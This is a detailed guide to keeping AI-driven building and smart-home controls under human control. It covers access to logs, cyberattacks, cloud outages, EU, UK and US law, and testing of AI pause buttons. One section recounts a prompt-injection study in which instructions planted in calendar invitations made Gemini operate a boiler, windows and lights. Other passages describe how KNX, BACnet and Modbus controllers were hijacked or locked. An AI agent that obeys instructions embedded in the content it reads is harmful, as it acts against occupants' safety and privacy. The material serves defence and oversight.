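|---|---|---|
| Lodger | AI commands in the lodger's bedroom and shared rooms | Activity in other bedrooms |
| Either adult | AI commands throughout the house | When the lodger used the bedroom lights or heating |
| Landlord | Equipment faults that need repair | Door, motion, camera and bedroom records |
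| Outside agent | Current readings from the devices it controls | History |
| Office occupant | AI commands in the rooms they use | Which colleague asked for a change |
| Operator | All commands, with the accounts that sent them | Nothing hidden, but the operator may use the log only to run the building |
| Employer | Monthly totals for the floor | Individual requests |

Removing names from a record does not always make it anonymous. If one employee regularly works late, a list of heating overrides after 10 pm effectively shows that person's hours, even if it mentions only the room. The employer should get a total for late working only when at least five people have contributed to it. The operator may still need the individual entries to find out why the air handler ran until midnight, but should not pass them to the employee's manager.

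## Protecting the controls against attack and outage

Good records help people find out what went wrong, but they don't restore the heating when nobody can reach the controls. People can lose control of a building in four ways. An outsider may trick the AI into giving commands, or lock the owner out of the equipment. A network or cloud service may fail. An attacker may also use the stop control to do harm, for example by turning off the heating in January.

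### The calendar invitation

A language model receives both its instructions and its information as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Anyone who can put text in front of an agent may therefore be able to command it, an attack called prompt injection. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated this in a home in *Invitation Is All You Need!*. They sent their own Google accounts calendar invitations containing instructions, which an attacker could do with only the victim's email address. After the user asked Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming events, it turned on a boiler, opened windows or switched on lights, though the user had not asked it to.

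The researchers rated 14 threats by impact and likelihood. They rated opening the windows critical, the highest of six levels, partly because a burglar could climb in but mainly because someone could photograph the person inside. They rated threats involving the boiler and the lights high. The paper reports that 73% of the threats were rated high or above, though its list shows 10 out of 14, or 71%.

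The researchers told Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working. Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and software that looks for injected instructions. It tested these measures internally.

Nassi and colleagues estimate that a good set of defences would lower the windows to medium risk and the boiler and lights to low. They calculated this rather than testing it. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, which cover the equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge and time an attacker needs, and how much the victim has to do:

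before: (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

after: (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17

Anything from 0.6 up to 1.2 counts as "unlikely", so the result only just qualifies. If an attacker could prepare in under a month, instead of the several months the researchers assume, the average would be 1.33 and the windows would be rated high again. Such fast preparation is quite possible, because attackers can now get help from much more capable AI models.

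Agents have also gained new ways to connect to homes since then. The protections in Google's own assistant may not cover an outside agent that connects through Home MCP and reads a calendar in its own software. Google's ban on these agents unlocking doors is a stronger protection because it applies even when an attacker has deceived the agent.

In the shared house, the narrowed agent can no longer reach the locks, the oven or the stair light. An attacker who deceived it could still change the room lights, the blinds and, within the hub's temperature limits, the heating. The adults could reduce the risk further by using one agent only to read messages and calendars, and a separate agent, which reads nothing from outside, to control devices.

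The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm any action that follows from outside material. They also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, but only as a last resort, because it relies on the user to notice the attack. Google Calendar can restrict automatic display to invitations from known senders. That would not stop a former partner, who is probably already a known sender.

### Locked out of the building

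Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021) describes a German engineering firm that suddenly lost contact with hundreds of devices it had installed in a client's office building. Attackers had wiped three-quarters of the devices on the building's KNX network, including light switches, motion detectors and shutter controls, and set a password that prevented anyone from reprogramming them. For several weeks, people had to light the building by flipping the central circuit breakers.

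The attackers got in through a connection left open to the internet. They then set a password called the BCU key, a KNX security feature meant to keep intruders from changing a device. The key has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, and the devices respond so slowly that trying every value would have taken more than a year. The manufacturers could not retrieve the key.

The firm called in Limes Security, which eventually found the key in the memory of one device. The attackers had used the same key on every device, so the firm could reprogram them all and had the building working again within 30 minutes. Recovery would have been much harder if each device had had a different key.

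Other buildings suffered similar attacks. The owners of one believed the attackers had entered through a temporary gateway that builders had forgotten to remove. CISA's *KNX Protocol* (2023) confirms that attackers were exploiting the weakness, which affects certain devices that have no key set. Someone standing beside the device could do the same without a network.

The KNX Association used to warn that devices might have to go back to the manufacturer if their key was lost. By 2023 it was recommending that installers always set a key and give it to the building's owner. Losing the key is still a risk, because an installer who goes out of business with the only copy can lock the owner out as effectively as an attacker could.

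The AI pause button would not restore control after a lock-out. If attackers wiped the office's field controllers, the dampers would not respond even if the gateway rejected every command from the optimiser, but staff could still run the fan with the hand-off-auto switch.

### Why controllers accept commands from anyone

Engineers designed many building protocols for private cables with no outside equipment connected. A controller had to check which device a message was for, but not whether the sender had permission. Modbus, a protocol common in heating plant, dates from 1979.

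Manufacturers later made versions of KNX and BACnet that run over ordinary computer networks. Brandstetter (2017) warns in *(in)security in building automation* that this greatly increases the opportunities for attack, because messages can now travel from one network to another. Many controllers still accept messages without checking who sent them. Owners keep this equipment for decades, and a new controller that requires proof of identity may be unable to communicate with the older ones around it.

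On the Swiss test rack, Verush connected to a lighting controller using its network address and port. It then listed the commands the controller supported, which included changing values, restarting the device and controlling its communication. By following the links between named objects, Verush could trace a room to the exact group of lights in it. An intruder could use the same information to choose a target.

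Verush cautions that a supported command may not work, because permissions and priorities may block it. But priorities do not stop an intruder who can write to any priority slot, because the intruder can choose a higher one.

BACnet Secure Connect (BACnet/SC), a newer version of the protocol, encrypts messages and requires each device to prove its identity with a digital certificate. A stranger who plugs a laptop into the network can't command the controllers without a certificate the building trusts. Older controllers can stay in use behind a router, but the messages between them and the router remain unprotected.

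The certificate proves which device is connecting but doesn't show whether its commands are sensible. An attacker who takes over the office's gateway can therefore send false setpoints with the gateway's valid certificate. Certificates also expire, so an operator who forgets to renew one may lose contact with the controllers even without an attack.

### When the cloud fails

On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services, which runs computers for many other companies, disrupted services around the world. Users reported that their Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers had stopped working, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025). The fault began at about 3 am on the US east coast, when many owners of Eight Sleep's heated, adjustable beds were using them. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* (2025)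 reports that some beds stayed at full heat, others stuck in a sitting position, and one woman had to unplug hers.

The company has since added a mode that lets a phone control the bed directly over Bluetooth. Eight Sleep's *Making the Pod outage-proof* calls this an automatic fallback, but the mode starts by itself only when the bed has been without Wi-Fi for five minutes. In a cloud outage, the company's staff have to enable it. Until they do, a sleeper may still have to unplug the bed. The bedtime schedule doesn't run in this mode, so the owner has to turn the bed on by hand.

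Local operation preserved more functions in some homes than in others. In *Is SmartThings having issues?*, a forum thread from the same outage, users of Samsung's home platform reported that automations kept running on the hub while the app could not control the same devices.

Others in the 2025 thread found that their automations failed too, while one person's Home Assistant system ran normally throughout. Samsung's status page reportedly showed no problem, so a household can't rely on such a page to work out whether the fault is in the house.

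Nine days later, an outage at Microsoft's cloud service affected Resideo, which makes thermostats and alarm equipment. Resideo's *3rd Party* (2025) reported trouble logging in to its app but no effect on the delivery of alarms. IsDown's *Resideo Smart Home App* (2025) reported that people who were already logged in could carry on, so logging out and back in to fix the problem could have made it worse. During server trouble a year earlier, the heating company tado° asked customers not to reset their devices, because they might not be able to set them up again straight away (Emcee, *Server Problems Update (25 November 2024)*, 2024).

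Thermostats with their own controls tend to cope better with outages. *Google Home users lose hands-free control of Nest Thermostats* (McNeal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 some people could not adjust their Nest thermostats by voice but could still use the app. The Independent found that during an earlier Nest outage, in dangerously cold weather, the thermostats still appeared to work but did not seem to keep to their usual schedules. A household that was asleep or away might not have noticed until the house was cold.

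A control on the wall may depend on a distant server. In September 2026 some users of Verkada's alarms could not arm or disarm them at the keypad, according to Pingoru's *Some users are unable to arm/disarm Alarms via keypad* (2026). Verkada had not yet given a cause, so the keypads may have failed for a reason unrelated to a server. Buyers should ask whether a keypad checks codes itself or sends them elsewhere to be checked.

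*Weekly Update 518* (Hunt, 2026) sets four sensible requirements for door locks: mains power, a lock that stays locked in a power cut, local control and a manual way out. Such a lock also needs a mechanical key or a backup battery, because a power cut could otherwise lock people out.

### When stopping the equipment is the attack

In January 2024, attackers targeted a district heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, during freezing weather. Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara report in *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (2024) that the attackers sent Modbus commands to the heating controllers, which made them report false measurements. The system then ran incorrectly and customers lost their heating. Repairs took almost two days.

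Accounts of the attack's scale differ. Graham and colleagues, who work for the security company Dragos, say it affected more than 600 apartment buildings. Ukraine's security service told The Record that it affected more than 600 households and that services were soon back (*FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter*, 2024). At 50 flats a building, 600 buildings would contain 30,000 homes. Local media reported disruption in a district of about 100,000 people, which fits Dragos's account better but doesn't confirm it.

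Either way, two days without heating is long enough to do damage. When it is −5 °C outside, a heavy building with a time constant of 50 hours cools from 21 °C to about 5 °C in 48 hours. A house with a time constant of nine hours reaches freezing in about 15 hours. These estimates ignore heat from people and cooking.

MITRE's *FrostyGoop Incident* (2024) notes that the attackers used legitimate Modbus commands. The effect was the same as if they had pressed an unprotected stop button. Modbus also has commands that restart a device's communications or make the device ignore further commands until it restarts. Engineers have good uses for both, but Graham and colleagues warn that attackers could use them to disable equipment.

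False measurements can also defeat the limits recommended earlier for the field controllers. Suppose the office's meeting room is at 16 °C but its sensor reports 24 °C. A heating setpoint of 20 °C is within the limits, yet the controller will keep the heating off because the reading is above the setpoint. A cheap thermometer that isn't connected to the network would reveal the problem.

### Who should be able to stop what

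Requiring a login on every stop control would keep out some attackers, but it would also lock out night workers, babysitters and anyone who has forgotten a password. With no logins at all, strangers could turn off the heating from another country.

Controls that anyone can use should be physical and local, and remote controls should require a login. A prankster at the office entrance can pause the AI on one floor, and somebody may see it happen, but an attacker with a vendor's account might be able to stop the heating in a thousand buildings at once. How much further protection each function needs depends on what would happen if it were stopped.

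| Function | What anyone on the spot can do | What needs a key, code or login | What limits abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Pause it | Pausing it remotely; restarting it | The timetable takes over |
| Heating in one room | Change it within the agreed range | Remote changes | The change expires after two hours |
| Boiler | Use the emergency switch beside it, where there is one | Any remote command | Remote commands can lower the heating but not stop it |
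| Ventilation | Use the emergency stop beside the fan, where there is one | Any remote shutdown | An alarm tells people to open windows or leave |
| Smoke control | Nothing | The firefighters' panel, using a key the fire service holds | The AI and remote accounts have no access |
| Doors | Get out | Getting in | The AI cannot unlock them |
| Cameras | Cover one in their own room | Turning off the one at the entrance | The household gets an alert if the entrance camera stops |

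Everyone can be allowed to use the AI pause button, because pressing it only returns the floor to its timetable. An attacker who blocked the AI's signal would trigger the watchdog, which has much the same effect. If the timetable is sound, nobody should get cold in either case.

Someone who sees a boiler smoking needs to stop it immediately, but an attacker with the same power could freeze the pipes. The emergency switch at the boiler should therefore stop it completely, while a remote "off" command should only lower the heating to a safe minimum, such as 10 °C. Anyone who needs a complete stop then has to go to the boiler, where they can also check for fire.

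Vendors need an extra limit because one account may cover many buildings. If a vendor's system shut down only ten buildings every 15 minutes, a command to shut down a thousand would take about a day to complete. That would give the vendor's staff time to notice an attack and cancel the remaining shutdowns. In an emergency at one building, someone there could still use the local controls.

Removing people's access can be more harmful than stopping equipment. An attacker who took over one adult's account in the shared house could remove the other adult and then change everything else without hurry. The household should have a second administrator account that it doesn't use day to day, with its password on paper in a safe place. If one of the adults may be abusive, the other should choose that place with an adviser.

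### Which defences to put in place first

Manual controls and a local timetable are the most valuable protection because they help whatever the cause. The circuit breakers in the German office worked when nearly everything else had failed. At home, local control can be a reason to choose one product over another. Fingas (2026) notes in *How to keep your smart home running* that most smart-home devices need Wi-Fi, but some use their own hubs and can work without the internet.

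Next, the operator should make sure nobody can reach the controllers directly from the internet. ABB's *Setting or activating the BCU key by a "Cyber Attack"* (2022) tells KNX installers that any remote connection must go through a virtual private network, an encrypted link that checks who is connecting. This costs little and would have closed the route the attackers used in Germany. The operator should also look for gateways left over from construction, which the inventory may have missed.

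Limiting the AI's permissions comes third. It ranks above stronger authentication because a deceived agent has a valid login, so checking its identity doesn't help.

The operator should then divide the network so that only the gateway and the operator's workstation can send commands to the field controllers. In Lviv, the company had not adequately separated its router, servers and heating controllers, and the attackers could send commands straight to the controllers.

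The owner should also prepare for recovery by keeping every device key and a copy of each controller's program away from the building's network. The German firm could restore its devices quickly once it had the key, but the key alone would not have replaced the programs the attackers had wiped.

Authenticated protocols such as KNX Secure and BACnet/SC are worth specifying whenever the owner replaces equipment. They are a lower priority because converting a whole building is expensive and because they don't protect against a cloud outage or a deceived agent.

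Monitoring comes last because it can't prevent an attack by itself, but it can shorten one. The investigators in Germany had no logs to help them trace the attackers, and Eberstaller's *House of Br1cks* recommends adding a logger to the KNX wiring. In Lviv, the attackers may have entered the network nine months before they cut the heating, so an operator should keep login records for at least a year. The Lviv attackers also installed older software on the controllers so that the company could no longer monitor them. An alarm should therefore go off when a controller stops reporting, and someone should go and check the controller.

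## Checking the design against AI, product and data law

The law requires some of these defences and some of the manual controls. Most of the laws bind the company that makes or sells a product, and few give any power to the people who live or work around it. The EU has the most detailed rules, so it is a sensible place to start. A designer can work out which EU laws apply by answering five questions in this order.

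| Question | Why it matters | Law, and when it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Is the AI a safety component? | Certain people may need to be able to override and stop it | AI Act, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Is the product connected? | Its maker must secure it and provide updates | Cyber Resilience Act, mostly from 11 December 2027 |
| Is it machinery? | The machine needs its own stop control | Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 |
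| Whose data does it hold? | They may be entitled to a copy | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), since 25 May 2018; Data Act, since 12 September 2025 |
| Who is the deployer? | Whoever uses a high-risk AI under their own authority must arrange its oversight | AI Act, on the same dates as above |

All five are binding law. Following a harmonised standard is usually optional, but authorities presume that a product that meets one complies with the law. Other standards and official guidance are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

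### How an AI becomes high-risk

The AI Act reserves its strictest design rules for "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be high-risk because of its role in a product that already has EU safety rules, such as a lift, a gas appliance or radio equipment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of the product or be such a product itself, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it before sale. An AI system can meet these conditions even if it is a remote cloud service or a software update.

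In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's definition of a safety component. An AI qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The amendment excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience, automation or performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger "health and safety".

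That exception does not mention property. Suppose a faulty optimiser turned off the heating over a freezing weekend and a pipe burst in an empty office. Read literally, the amendment would keep this optimiser outside the definition, because its failure endangered only property. The Commission's draft, published two months before the amendment, counted damage to property, but it isn't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

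### Is building AI low-risk?

The AI Act classifies an AI system by what it does and which product it belongs to, so two systems in the same building can be classified differently. Zech and colleagues state that the Act classifies building AI as low-risk because serious failures are rare, but the Act has no such category.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of heating and electricity. DATUREX's *Recital 55* reproduces the lawmakers' reason for this entry, which is that failures could endanger life and health "at large scale". That suggests the entry doesn't cover every boiler room. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, explains that the Commission's draft narrows the entry further, to cases where the organisation using the AI is a "critical entity", meaning one that a government has designated under a separate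 directive. A district heating company might be one, but an ordinary office would not.

The same software can therefore be high-risk at one site and not at another. An organisation does not have to tell its AI supplier that it is a critical entity, so the supplier may not know which rules apply. According to McCann FitzGerald, the organisation can instead write the high-risk requirements into its purchasing documents.

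Even a critical entity can use many kinds of AI without these duties. The draft excludes, for example, software that forecasts electricity demand and robots that patrol a heating plant but can only report what they find. It covers software that looks for anomalies in the grid's critical functions, such as shutdown procedures.

Lifts are a clearer exception to the claim. Under the Commission's draft, an AI that times a lift's doors and detects obstacles can be a safety component even if its maker intends it only to move people efficiently. EU law requires an independent body to assess lifts, so this AI would be high-risk. An AI that only chooses where empty lifts wait would probably not be.

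Similarly, software that optimises combustion in a gas boiler can be a safety component if a fault could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide, but software that only schedules the heating is not one if the worst result of a fault is discomfort or a higher bill.

Some building AI is illegal. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, lists emotion recognition at work among the practices that the Act prohibits. The ban has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. An office camera that dimmed the lights when people's faces looked tense would break the ban.

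The ban does not cover every system that monitors people. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission's draft excludes purely physical states, such as pain and fatigue, so a sensor that detects shivering would probably be legal. Calling an emotion an "attitude" does not avoid the rule. Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal but high-risk, as Statewatch's *Annex I* shows. A home assistant that guessed the lodger's mood from their voice would fall into that group.

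Zech and colleagues limit their evidence to heating, ventilation and lighting, and their conclusion is right for most of that equipment. A manager who applied it to a whole building could overlook a lift controller that needs a stop function or a prohibited camera feature.

### What Article 14 requires

High-risk systems must meet the Act's rules on human oversight. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official copy of the amended text, puts the main duty on the provider, the company that develops the AI or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs.

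As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", those people must be able to understand what the AI can and can't do, interpret its output, notice when it is behaving oddly and stay aware of the temptation to trust it too much. They must also be able to decide not to use it, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

Stopping the AI that times a lift's doors must not disable the sensor that prevents them from closing on someone. The provider can build oversight measures into the AI or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The Act does not say where a stop button should go or how quickly it should work.

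Under Article 14, only the people whom the deployer assigns to oversee the AI may press the stop button or use the other oversight powers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Deployers must also monitor the AI and keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Home Assistant keeps detailed history for ten days by default, which would be far too short for a high-risk system. If deployers have reason to think that using the AI as instructed could endanger people, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

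Employers have to tell workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at work. This duty falls on "deployers who are employers", which leaves a gap in rented offices. If a landlord runs a high-risk lift controller, the landlord is the deployer but does not employ the tenants' staff. The tenants employ them but may not be deployers, so on a literal reading nobody has to tell the staff.

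These duties mostly don't apply to households. The definition of a deployer in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* excludes people using AI in a "personal non-professional activity". A company that ran an agent in its rented flats would be a deployer. It is less clear whether the adults in the shared house become deployers by taking rent from a lodger.

An AI system can still be high-risk even if a person approves its decisions, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems just by adding an "approve" button.

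Under the amended Act, deployers of any AI, including the office optimiser, must take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI they use, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A short lesson on the pause button and the fallback timetable would be a sensible measure.

### When the duties begin

The amendment postponed the rules for the Act's listed uses, including critical infrastructure and emotion recognition, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU says the delay is partly because technical standards are late.

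Only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had been published when the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) was updated in October 2026, according to that page, and it covers providers' quality management. A company designing a stop function under Article 14 therefore has no harmonised standard to follow.

Older systems may never have to comply with the high-risk rules. If a company puts an AI lift controller into use in July 2028, the rules will apply only if its design later changes significantly, and lifts can stay in service for decades. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a town hall may need to upgrade a controller that a private office can keep as it is.

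### Machinery

The air handler on the office floor counts as machinery because a motor drives its fan. Household appliances such as the oven mostly come under other rules.

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires a machine to have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and the stop command must take priority over start commands. Most machines also need an emergency stop, unless one would not reduce the risk. The optimiser keeps running after these controls stop the fan.

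Other clauses deal with software and require control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazard. If a machine's control system can change its own behaviour and work with some autonomy, people must be able to correct it at all times to keep the machine safe. Such a system must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.

The regulation also requires a machine to keep a log of interventions and safety-software versions for five years after each software upload. If software performs a safety function, data on its safety decisions must be available for a year. Manufacturers keep both records to show authorities that the machine complies, so an occupant who wants to know why a fan stopped has no right to see them.

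Since the 2026 amendment, only a few of the AI Act's provisions apply directly to AI-enabled machinery, and Article 14 isn't one of them, according to the law firm Steptoe. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The amendment lists what those additions must reflect, including the rules on human oversight and providers' logs, but the list omits Article 26. A factory or office using high-risk AI machinery may therefore have a machine with a stop function but no duty under the AI Act to assign a trained person to use it. Lifts remain under the full Act, so their deployers keep that duty.

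### Connected products

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including thermostats, hubs and field controllers. It also covers a manufacturer's cloud service if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

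By then, products must control who can access them and protect their essential functions even after an attack. They must record relevant internal activity, such as access to data or changes to it, but let the user turn this recording off. In a shared house, the user who turns off the log may not be the person who later needs it. Users must also be able to erase all their data and settings permanently, which helps someone removing a hub.

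The Cyber Resilience Act does not require a manual control. It may prevent a stranger from turning down the heating, but it gives the lodger no way to overrule an agent with a valid login. Under the 2026 amendment, a high-risk AI that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements will generally count as meeting the AI Act's too.

ETSI EN 303 645, a European security standard for consumer devices last updated in 2024, comes closer. It recommends that devices keep working locally when they lose their network connection, and recover cleanly after a power cut. This would have helped the owners of the overheated beds. But the standard is voluntary, and even manufacturers that follow it don't have to make their devices work locally.

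### Whose data, and who can see it

The Data Act gives the user of a connected product access to the data the product generates, and the user can ask the company holding the data to share it with someone else. Products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must make the data directly accessible to the user where relevant and technically feasible.

A "user" is someone who owns the product, has a contractual right to use it for a time, or receives a service connected with it. If the lodger's rental agreement includes the bedroom thermostat, the lodger may qualify. The data could show when the radiator's setting changed, but the right does not cover conclusions that an AI draws from the data, so the lodger may not learn why it changed.

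Rights under the GDPR depend instead on whom the data describes. An office worker can ask their employer for a copy of their personal data, and the employer must normally provide it within a month. This could include overrides linked to a room that only that worker uses. Families keeping records for purely personal reasons are exempt, but the companies that supply their hubs and agents are not.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Where it permits such decisions, the person can often ask for a human to intervene. Turning a radiator down by two degrees would rarely be significant enough. Cutting off a sick tenant's heating might be, but the tenant would have to make that case, probably while still without heating.

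### Britain and the United States

British law also does more to secure connected products than to keep people in control of them. Since 29 April 2024, makers of most consumer smart devices have had to avoid universal default passwords, provide a way to report security problems and publish how long they will provide updates. These rules draw on three parts of ETSI EN 303 645, but not its advice on local operation.

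British workplace law is older and in some ways more useful. The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 require employers, where appropriate, to provide stop controls that are easy to reach and override the controls that start equipment or change how it runs. The Workplace (Health, Safety and Welfare) Regulations 1992 require a reasonable indoor temperature and enough thermometers for workers to check it. Workers in Britain therefore have a right to check the room temperature, though they may have no right to pause the optimiser.

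The US federal lockout rule requires employers to isolate machines from their energy sources before anyone services them, if an unexpected start could cause injury. Push buttons and selector switches, such as the air handler's hand-off-auto switch, do not count as isolation.

California has required "reasonable" security features in connected devices since 2020. New York City regulates the temperature indoors, requiring landlords to keep rented homes at 62 °F (16.7 °C) or above at night from October to May, whatever the weather. An AI agent that held a tenant's bedroom at 16 °C on those nights would put the landlord in breach, even if nobody knew an AI was involved.

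The main US guidance on controlling AI is voluntary. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises organisations to have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI that does not behave as intended, and to assign responsibility for doing so. An owner could make this advice binding on a supplier by writing it into the supplier's contract.

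### The controllability standard

ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) is an international technical specification about keeping automated AI systems controllable. It covers how to observe an AI's state, how to transfer control, what resources the transfer takes, how to handle uncertainty during it and how to check that it works.

This suits the office watchdog well. A designer could use the specification to document the test that proves the timetable is in control, the airflow until the timetable takes over, and the length of that delay, which is one drawback of the transfer.

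The specification is voluntary and is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act. It also leaves open who in a building should be allowed to take control.

### Classifying three systems

**The office optimiser** is very unlikely to be high-risk. Its purpose is to save energy, the field controllers enforce limits on temperature and airflow, and the air handler has its own safety devices. The classification would need to be reassessed if someone connected the optimiser to gas burners or removed those limits. Even then, the AI would be high-risk only if it belonged to a product that needs an independent assessment.

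The operator should record this reasoning with the date and recheck it after each major change. SRD Rechtsanwälte notes that several interacting components can count as one system under the Commission's draft, so a supplier can't necessarily keep an optimiser outside the rules by selling its safety functions as a separate program.

**An AI that controls smoke dampers** has a safety function, because it is meant to keep smoke away from people, but it may not be high-risk under the AI Act. EU rules on construction products cover smoke dampers, and the Act does not include those rules in its list of product laws. The AI would need to qualify as high-risk another way, for example as part of machinery that needs an independent assessment.

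AI used in critical infrastructure can also count as high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of an AI that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Similar software in an ordinary office could fall outside the high-risk rules, although the people there would need just as much protection from smoke. Fire codes would still apply, and the safest design is still the one recommended earlier, in which the AI has no access to smoke control.

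**The home agent**, limited to room lights, blinds and heating, is also unlikely to be high-risk. The Commission's draft treats most smart-home AI this way, with possible exceptions for locks, thermostats and child-lock functions, especially where children or vulnerable people live. Most of these devices are radio equipment, and their makers can generally assess electrical and physical safety themselves. An agent that could endanger the child by turning on the oven might therefore meet the first condition for being high-risk but not the second.

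According to SRD Rechtsanwälte, a general-purpose AI can become high-risk if its provider does not consistently rule out high-risk uses in its instructions and advertising. An installer who adapts such an AI for a high-risk purpose, such as controlling lift doors, can become its provider and take on the design duties. The original provider must then cooperate with the installer, unless it clearly specified that its AI must not be converted to high-risk uses.

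### What an occupant can demand

None of these rules gives an occupant who is neither the buyer nor the operator a general right to switch off a building's AI. Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest, but it gives powers to people the deployer chooses, and it covers only high-risk systems, which most building AI is not. An occupant can ask for their own data, complain to the authorities about a breach of the Act and, in some places, insist on a warm room, but all of these take longer than using an off switch.

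The appliance, garage-door and emergency-stop rules described earlier help anyone within reach, but they stop equipment rather than an AI. The British override for car chargers belongs to the owner, and California's law for survivors of abuse removes a person's access, not an AI's.

Two smaller gaps also affect owners. None of these laws specifically requires a building's systems to let someone revoke one AI's login without affecting the timetable or other users. Manufacturers have to test many products before selling them, but these laws do not generally require an owner to test the AI's stop control in the finished building.

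A lease, a staff policy or a house agreement can fill the largest gap with one sentence: "Anyone here may pause the AI without giving a reason, and only the operator may restart it." The owner then has to buy a system that supports this rule, because a written agreement alone cannot make a gateway reject commands.

| Rule, status and date | Overrule | Pause | Revoke | Audit | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
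| AI Act, high-risk systems (law, 2027–28) | Assigned overseers | Assigned overseers | They can stop using the AI; nothing specific on logins | Logs for at least six months | Before sale |
| Machinery Regulation (law, 2027) | Stops the machine | No | No | Safety records, for authorities | Before sale |
| Cyber Resilience Act (law, 2027) | No | No | User can erase data and settings | Activity log, which the user can turn off | Regular security tests by the maker |
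| Data Act (law, 2025) | No | No | No | Device data, for its user | No |
| GDPR (law, 2018) | Only some decisions with major effects | No | No | A person's own data | No |
| British and Californian device security laws (2024 and 2020) | No | No | No | No | No |
| British work equipment rules (law, 1998) | Stops the equipment | No | No | No | Inspections in some cases |
| US lockout rule (law, 1990) | Isolates the machine for servicing | No | No | No | Yearly check of the procedure |
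| ETSI EN 303 645 (voluntary standard, 2024) | Recommends local operation | No | User can erase data | No | Separate test specification |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 (voluntary specification, 2024) | Methods for transferring control | Methods for transferring control | No | Observing the AI's state | Methods for checking the transfer |
| NIST framework (voluntary guidance, 2023) | Assigned staff | Assigned staff | Advises a way to deactivate the AI | Advises monitoring | Advises regular testing |

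## Testing the controls and watching how people use them

A lease can give everyone the right to pause the AI, but someone still has to test the pause button. The owner should therefore write an acceptance test, a set of trials the system must pass before the owner accepts it from the installer.

### A test that can fail

If the AI and the timetable both set the temperature to 21 °C, pressing the pause button won't show whether it works. Before testing the office floor, the operator should ask the supplier to have the optimiser set every room to 23 °C while the timetable stays at 21 °C. In the shared house, an adult can have the agent set the heating two degrees above the schedule.

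The equipment needs checking before the controls, because a stuck damper can make a working stop control look faulty. *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings* (Crowe, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses software fault reports on more than 60,000 pieces of equipment. On any given day, the software reported a fault on 40% of air handlers and 30% of the air-supply boxes that serve individual rooms. At the 30% rate, about six of the office's 20 air-supply boxes would have a reported fault on the day of the test.

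Software can do much of this checking. *Cultivating the Next Generation of Analytics Software* (Granderson, Velmurugan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that fully opened the dampers of nine such boxes, closed them, then set them half open, and compared the airflow with what engineers would expect. Another test changed a box's setpoints early in the morning so that it idled, heated and cooled for about 30 minutes each. Changing setpoints may be less risky than commanding a damper directly, because the controller's own logic keeps running.

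The tester then presses each stop control with the network up, with the network down and while the AI is busy. The pass marks below are illustrative and apply to the AI pause buttons.

| What to measure | Office floor | Shared house |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop, network up | All 20 setpoints return to 21 °C within a minute | The agent's commands have no effect after ten seconds |
| Time to stop, internet unplugged | The same, and the AI stays paused when the connection returns | The same |
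| Time to stop, local link cut | With the gateway cut off, setpoints return to 21 °C within 37 minutes | With the hub unplugged, every device works by hand |
| Time to stop, AI busy | Within a minute, when the optimiser has written about half its setpoints | Within ten seconds, halfway through a request to close four blinds and turn down every radiator |
| Share of actuators covered | 22 of 22 | 19 of 19 |
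| Commands left standing | None in slot 14 | No temperatures or timers from the agent; every automation has a named owner |
| Comfort during fallback | Occupied rooms stay at 20–24 °C, with carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million, for a working day | Bedrooms follow the heating schedule overnight |

The 37 minutes allow for the field controllers' own timers, because a gateway that has lost contact with the controllers can't clear their slots. The test includes reconnecting the internet because delayed commands may arrive then.

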